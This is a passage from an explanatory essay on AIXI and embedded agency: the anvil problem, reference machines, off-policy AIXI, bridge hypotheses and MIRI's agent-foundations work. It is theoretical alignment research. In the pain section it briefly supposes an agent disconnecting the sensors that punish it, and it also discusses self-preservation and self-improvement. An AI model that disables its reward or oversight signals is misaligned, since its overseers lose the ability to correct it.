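If the mortal program is 20 bits longer than the immortal one, $p$ is about one in a million. Dropping the anvil is worth 100.9999 points, so AIXI drops it. If the immortal program is 15 bits longer, AIXI gives itself about one chance in 33,000 of surviving. Dropping the anvil is then worth 0.003 points, so AIXI doesn't drop it.

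AIXI drops the anvil only if the mortal program is at least seven bits longer than the other program. Rob's argument therefore works only if the difference in length is large enough to outweigh what AIXI stands to lose. A bigger reward for surviving the anvil reduces the difference required. If the reward were 200 points, one extra bit would be enough to make AIXI drop it.

The dispute between Cyan and itaibn0 over which program is shorter was in effect about the sign of this difference. Both programs need the bits that single out AIXI's chip, which itaibn0 stressed, so those bits cancel and the lengths differ only by the rules for what to print when the chip is gone. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn that the chip supplies its percepts, whereas the immortal program's exception for the chip is false. But no observation has contradicted that exception yet. Neither commenter measured any programs.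 The gap could be a few bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of a program that simulates a robot and its laboratory.

Seeing parts of itself destroyed could change what AIXI predicts about its own destruction. In another comment, itaibn0 imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and pools their data. Each time it loses a machine, it stops seeing and acting in that location, and predicting the same for the last machine would be a simple extrapolation. The user lmm asked why AIXI should care about a blank screen in one city. itaibn0 replied that even a naturalized agent has no reason to mind losing machines if the loss does not reduce what it achieves.

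### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the universal computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translator, so changing machines alters the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant. In pure prediction, this adds only a limited number of errors, which later data correct. But the constant can easily exceed 20 bits, and an agent that makes one error about an anvil may receive no later data. Rob's claim that a halting program needs an extra instruction is reasonable for ordinary machines, but on a machine whose programs stop producing output unless an instruction keeps them going, the immortal program would need the extra bits.

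Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can determine almost everything AIXI does. They took an arbitrary computable policy and built a machine that gives heavy weight to one special environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever after the first departure. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the special environment outweighs the ordinary mixture of environments by 100 to 1, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Since it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards.

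The policy could be to avoid all anvils, or to drop one at noon if the expected reward for doing so is high enough under the ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter deliberately chose badly behaved machines. A more natural choice might well rule these out, but there is no agreed definition of "natural". They concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", although it may still serve as a gold standard. Whether AIXI would drop the anvil therefore depends on which machine is specified.

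### Learning from harmless tampering

AIXI might not have to depend on its prior if gentle interference could teach it that its decisions rely on hardware. People learned this about themselves partly because electrodes in the brain change behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn this way, then found that they had been using different definitions of how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen. The usual definition of AIXI as the best policy does not specify this, because such histories never arise when the policy runs correctly.

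Suppose engineers hold a magnet to AIXI's chip. AIXI's policy selects "left", but the magnet changes the output to "right" and the right arm moves. The simplest extension of AIXI lets it read "right" in its record and plan from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a game controller from a friend who has been playing badly. Like the new player, AIXI learns from the earlier moves how its environment responds to "right", but it learns nothing about why the wrong move occurred. Wyeth concedes that this version may eventually destroy itself.

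Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores the record of its actions and works from its percepts:

1. It calculates which action it would have chosen in the first cycle.
2. It combines that action with the percept that actually arrived, and calculates what it would have chosen in the second cycle.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, which multiplies the running time by roughly the number of cycles so far.
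4. It judges its hypotheses against this reconstructed history and picks the next action.

The reconstructed history now contains the choice "left" followed by a camera image of the right arm moving. A program can fit this history by including a law that magnets near a certain chip turn one action into another. Wyeth calls such a mismatch "action corruption".

Wyeth thinks this agent would not decide that physics controls everything and that its choices have no effect. When nobody is tampering, AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from the physics of its chip, but the agent can calculate them exactly. The hypothesis that its choices move the arm therefore predicts better in normal operation, while the physical hypothesis predicts better when a magnet is present.

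Wyeth proved an equivalence. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ a computable rule that sometimes changes the chosen action. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment with the same corruption built into its own laws. Then

$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side is the expected reward of off-policy AIXI when something corrupts its actions, and the right side is the expected reward of ordinary, uncorrupted AIXI in the altered environment. Tampering is therefore no harder for off-policy AIXI to deal with than an unusual set of physical laws. This makes the specialist's reply about swapped arms precise.

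The theorem does not cover anvils, so Wyeth adds an informal argument with further assumptions. Engineers must have built a very good approximation of AIXI and, before giving it powerful motors, must teach it about the outside world and tamper with its hardware without doing lasting damage. The agent will then favor programs that use the physics of the chip to explain how the tampering corrupted its actions. A short program of this kind will probably also predict that a falling anvil would corrupt the agent's actions permanently, perhaps with zero reward forever. The reference entry *Anvil Problem* now mentions redefining off-policy behavior as a possible patch.

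The argument is plausible, and it requires much less from the trainers than a separate punishment for every danger. Like the anvil calculation, it works only if the physical program is short enough to dominate. The theorem also assumes that the agent correctly remembers its percepts and calculates its choices, so it doesn't cover Rob's example of a magnet that alters a memory cell unless the resulting change in behaviour is computable. Wyeth's proposal has the advantage of leaving AIXI's hypothesis space unchanged, unlike joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, and reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself.

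### Pain

Commenters pointed out to Wyeth that the comparison with human dualists is weak because people feel pain. People who cannot feel it have gone blind from poking their own eyes, jumped off roofs to impress friends, and walked on injured feet until they needed an amputation. If pain is the main reason other people avoid such injuries, the survival of human dualists is poor evidence that AIXI would be safe without it.

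*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses human pain as one example of learning at two levels. A slow but accurate outer signal, such as death, trains and constrains a faster but fallible inner one, such as pain. Many ancestors had to die for people to inherit a useful sense of pain. AIXI has no ancestors, so its engineers would have to supply the equivalent.

Wyeth agrees that this would be wise. Engineers already have to decide where AIXI's rewards come from, and sensors on the robot could lower the reward when something strains or strikes it. AIXI would learn to avoid these signals long before it understood what they meant, without anyone having to explain to it what its body is. The sensors would also keep working after the trainers left, so AIXI could not escape punishment by waiting until nobody was near the button, though it could try to disconnect the sensors. Wyeth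 expects a sufficiently capable off-policy AIXI to protect itself even without pain, but thinks that engineers would then have to guard it until it had learned enough to look after its own hardware.

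## Self-improvement and the search for an embedded replacement

Late in the dialogue, Rob asks Xia not to "fixate too much on the anvil problem". He wants an agent that can reason about any change to its own design, including improvements. This is harder than self-preservation, because an agent can stay fairly safe by leaving its hardware alone, but to improve itself it has to tell good changes from bad ones.

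### Whether a Cartesian agent can improve itself

As with dangers, Xia suggests that trainers could reward AIXItl, this time whenever it starts doing something to its hardware that looks like an improvement. Rob replies that AIXItl would then learn which actions make people press the reward button, rather than which changes make it more intelligent. It cannot foresee how a new processor would change its decisions, so it has little besides the rewards to guide it. If its trainers overlook a useful upgrade or reward a useless one, AIXItl will repeat their mistake. Rob concludes that the best Cartesian agents might avoid destroying themselves but would not undergo an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. He therefore thinks they are unlikely to become superintelligences, whether dangerous or friendly.

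That conclusion does not follow if a Cartesian agent can build other machines. A new computer is part of the environment and its answers arrive as percepts, so AIXItl could learn to value it as a tool. Rob comes close to admitting this when he says that an immortal AIXI, building computable AIs to work in the world, would soon learn not to make them Cartesian. An agent that never improved itself might still start an intelligence explosion by building a better successor, if it could survive its failed attempts.

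Wyeth largely accepts Rob's premise. After rereading the dialogue, Wyeth credited Bensinger with "a lot of good points" but found no central argument that Wyeth had not already addressed. Wyeth thought the discussion of death was partly wrong because it ignored programs that fall silent without halting. On self-improvement, Wyeth basically agreed that AIXI learns but does not edit its own code, and answered that the model was never meant to do so, because it specifies optimal intelligence, which has nothing to improve. Wyeth suggested that self-improvement might be better understood as turning a weak approximation of AIXI into a stronger one, using ideas from outside the theory.

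Wyeth presented these replies as rebuttals of nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later called that "a drastic overstatement" and judged many of the criticisms "roughly correct but insufficiently formal".

The remaining disagreement is about what an ideal should do. Engineers can learn from AIXI how well a perfect agent would choose, but not how a limited machine should decide which part of itself to change. Rob considers this a serious gap. Wyeth would welcome a proof that direct approximations of AIXI cannot improve themselves, because it might show how to build useful systems that don't pose the danger of self-improvement. Others also still use AIXI as a theoretical model, for example in *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*.

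### Bridge hypotheses

Rob's alternative begins with how an agent's experience connects to the physical world. Under AIXI's fixed rule, the agent perceives whatever symbols the environment program prints. It can be unsure which program is running, but it cannot represent the possibility that the "3" it perceives is the same thing as a pattern of bits in a simulated chip. Rob would replace the rule with bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to the agent's own experiences and computations.

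Each of the agent's theories would then have two parts. The first describes a world that follows its own laws, and the second locates the agent's experiences within it. Bensinger proposes favouring simple worlds and simple bridges but gives no formula. The most direct version would give a world $w$ and a bridge $b$ a weight of about

$$2^{-(\ell(w)+\ell(b))}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of each description in bits. Suppose a robot considers two bridges. According to one, it sees whatever its camera chip records. The other adds that if something crushes the chip, the robot will see what the chip would have recorded. Both fit its past equally well, but the second takes longer to describe, so the robot expects to see nothing after the anvil lands. Another bridge could connect its memory of cycle 40 to a particular memory cell, and the robot could then predict that a magnet would change what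 it remembers.

For camera images, this prior differs little from AIXI's, since AIXI's programs can already read percepts from a simulated chip. The gain comes from the bridges to memory and decisions. A commenter called laofmoonster doubted even that, and asked how a bridge hypothesis would encode, in a way that changes behaviour, that one end of the bridge has a "self". This is a good question, because Bensinger describes what the agent would believe but not how it would choose actions. An agent that expects a magnet to alter its memory also needs a planning rule that accounts for the alteration.

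Xia objects that "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm." Nobody has shown that the new prior would give better results, and it may have worse flaws that are hard to see while it is so vague. Rob accepts this as "a completely reasonable worry at this point", but says it would not make AIXI any less flawed. Xia answers that a flaw nobody can avoid is not much of a flaw. Rob argues that people can avoid it, since they don't drop anvils on their own heads. That is evidence that something better is possible, but it does not show that bridge hypotheses are responsible, since pain and parents also protect people.

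### When other agents can read the code

The dispute over anvils depends on which programs are shorter, but some failures don't depend on program length. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considered an agent closely modelled on AIXI in an environment that could read and rewrite the agent's code. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares of MIRI later described a game he had designed that, for a similar reason, AIXItl cannot win.

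Two robots play on a grid with two cells. AIXItl controls one that carries cargo worth $1, while the other, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade, but only if it can read in the first robot's code that the robot is bound to go through with the deal. The game lasts five steps, and the robots repeat it as often as AIXItl needs to learn the rules. To win, the robot must:

1. move into Omega's cell;
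2. arrange the first eight registers of its own machine so that they plainly commit it to dropping its cargo next;
3. drop the $1 cargo while Omega drops the $100 cargo;
4. pick up the $100 cargo;
5. carry it home.

A short program written for the purpose can do all this. AIXItl fails at the second step because its actions control only the machine's output register, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. Soares grants that an AIXItl outside the game could write a winning program for the robot, and that it fails only when it runs on the machine whose code matters.

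Soares considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own code, but points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl. It might replace itself with a program that had no model of its environment. A commenter suggested a safer arrangement in which each of AIXItl's actions is a complete program, which the robot runs to the end before restoring AIXItl from a backup. To AIXItl, this is an ordinary exchange of actions and percepts. The arrangement seems to answer the narrow claim that a machine running AIXItl cannot rewrite its code, but the commenter acknowledged that AIXItl still would not understand that it might die and would have no control over the backup.

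Wyeth thinks such situations "occur approximately never in practice" and that people would not do well in them either. For example, if a doctor required a particular pattern of activity on a brain scan before treating a patient, most patients could not produce it at will. They could at most direct their attention towards certain kinds of thought. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability. An inner core would choose the computations of an outer layer and observe the results, so thoughts would become part of its actions and percepts.

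That would help less in a game about heat. Soares (2015) uses this game in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* to show why an agent's physical form matters. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. AIXItl works through an enormous number of programs before every action, so it would overheat even if it intended to take only one prize. Wyeth's inner core would still do all this computation. Wyeth also considers the heat example far-fetched, and a Cartesian agent that computed less could take the single prize without overheating. But such an agent could not choose to think less to save the prize, because how much it thinks is not one of its actions.

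### From naturalized induction to embedded agency

MIRI's research programme tried to state the problem precisely before solving it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, note that for an agent outside its environment, Solomonoff had settled which environments are possible, how much weight to give each one and how to score the agent's predictions. They ask for equally definite answers for an agent inside its environment.

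Soares explains why Solomonoff's answers do not carry over to an agent inside the world. Such an agent should consider only environments that contain it, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for an environment to contain a given program. It is also unclear how to score the agent. It might build a better sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict, and Solomonoff's problem does not specify whether either should count as success. The agent also needs a measure of simplicity for possible realities, which need not all be Turing machines. These questions identify the mathematics missing behind Xia's complaint, but they remain open.

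Soares and Fallenstein also discuss the problem Bensinger called preference solipsism, and find a further difficulty with goals about the world rather than the agent's rewards. They consider an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Even if its designers define diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms, the agent may come to model the world using quantum physics, and must then work out what in that model counts as an atom. jimrandomh's proposal to define utility over a model of the world would face the same problem.

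*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) brings these questions together by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, has no fixed channels for input and output, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant consider the AIXI equation a good theory of Alexei and say that nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy. They divide the search for one into four overlapping problems: embedded world-models, robust delegation, subsystem alignment and decision theory.

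Rob's main complaint falls under embedded world-models, the problem of how an agent can model a world that is bigger than itself and includes it. Demski and Garrabrant list naturalized induction here. They mention bridge hypotheses as one possible approach, but question "whether this is the right structure at all" and remark that babies do not seem to learn this way. They also defend AIXI, arguing that it need not assume the world is computable because, in any world, its predictions will do nearly as well as those of any computable predictor. But they object that it does this by being far larger than the world it predicts.

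The complaint about self-improvement falls under robust delegation. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has to trust reasoning that it cannot fully check. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, makes it hard for an agent to justify trusting a reasoner more powerful than itself. A naturalized agent would therefore need more than a realistic model of its processor to improve itself intelligently, as Rob thinks it would.

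Subsystem alignment asks how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole, which the dialogue does not discuss. Decision theory raises a difficulty that AIXI avoids and that Rob's replacement might not. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, knows its own code, and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it proves this statement:

*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.*

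If the agent found a proof, it would take the $5, and the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable. With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. AIXI avoids this mistake because it treats its next action as a free choice and never tries to prove what the action will be. It can do this because of the boundary that Rob wants to remove.

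These works take up several of Rob's complaints, but they do not show that the dialogue influenced them. Soares and Fallenstein credit the question of naturalized induction to a 2013 work by Bensinger that predates the dialogue. Demski and Garrabrant cite *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an earlier post in his sequence, as their source for bridge hypotheses, and do not cite the dialogue.

### Agents that can model themselves

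AIXI is absent from its own hypothesis space, and Reflective AIXI fixes this with a reflective oracle. Normally, a machine that can answer questions about a class of programs must be more powerful than those programs, but a reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Consistently answering "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the oracle picks between them at random with equal chances. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

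Researchers at MIRI added programs with access to such an oracle to AIXI's hypotheses. The resulting agent is no more powerful than the environments it considers, so those environments can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They point out that a computer can approximate one such oracle, with answers that eventually settle on the right ones, a better result than anyone has shown for ordinary AIXI. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and it is not clear how it would treat self-improvement. It also resolves only part of Rob's argument about twins. The agent could model its twin exactly, but it would still need a reason to apply what it learned to its own hardware.

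*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this approach for agents that learn alongside other agents. Each agent needs to give some probability to how the others really behave, which is difficult when they are all trying to predict one another. The paper gives two solutions that work for embedded agents. One uses a new oracle that answers questions about the forecasts of a universal predictor which itself relies on the oracle. The other uses the older reflective oracle and combines all programs that can consult it. The reflective oracle can also support agents with different priors at the same time. This makes matheist's room full of AIXI-like machines easier to analyze, although an agent that models its neighbours exactly may still lack a model of what a magnet would do to its own memory.

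Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do later and looks for the best action one step ahead, whereas AIXI assumes that all its later choices will be optimal. This removes the assumption that AIXI's decision rule will never change, which was central to Rob's argument. Self-AIXI's guarantees require an optimal policy to be among those it considers, which reflective oracles can ensure. But its prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, with a separate weight for each, and Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes it less general than their joint AIXI. The prior gives no extra weight to a single set of physical laws for explaining both the laboratory and the robot's decisions.

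Joint AIXI can give that credit because it applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its actions affect what it believes about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and one predicts a 90% chance that the agent will press left while the other predicts 10%. Once the agent presses left, the first hypothesis has a probability of 90%. In ordinary AIXI, pressing left would not favour either hypothesis until a percept arrived.

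Surprisingly, this means joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that echoes each action, so that pressing 1 gives a percept of 1 and pressing 0 gives a percept of 0. If the echo program has a weight of one in a million, ordinary AIXI's probability for the whole correct series of percepts never falls below about one in a million, which limits how often it can give the correct next percept a low probability. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the same series falls to zero.

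The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the theorem does not show that it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy in rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The rescaled version eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps supplying percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions, but it is unknown whether this extends to environments that involve chance. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's chance of death, so AIXI loses its existing way of representing its own death.

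Other researchers have moved further from AIXI. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

Vanessa Kosoy presented infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 as "a formal theory of naturalized induction" and discussed the work, done with Alexander Appel, on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP in 2022. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst one in the set, so it can reason about a world too large for it to model exactly. The physicalist version adds hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running, including the agent's own. It is therefore a direct attempt to supply the mathematics that Xia found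 missing, although it abandons the Solomonoff framework that Xia wanted to keep.
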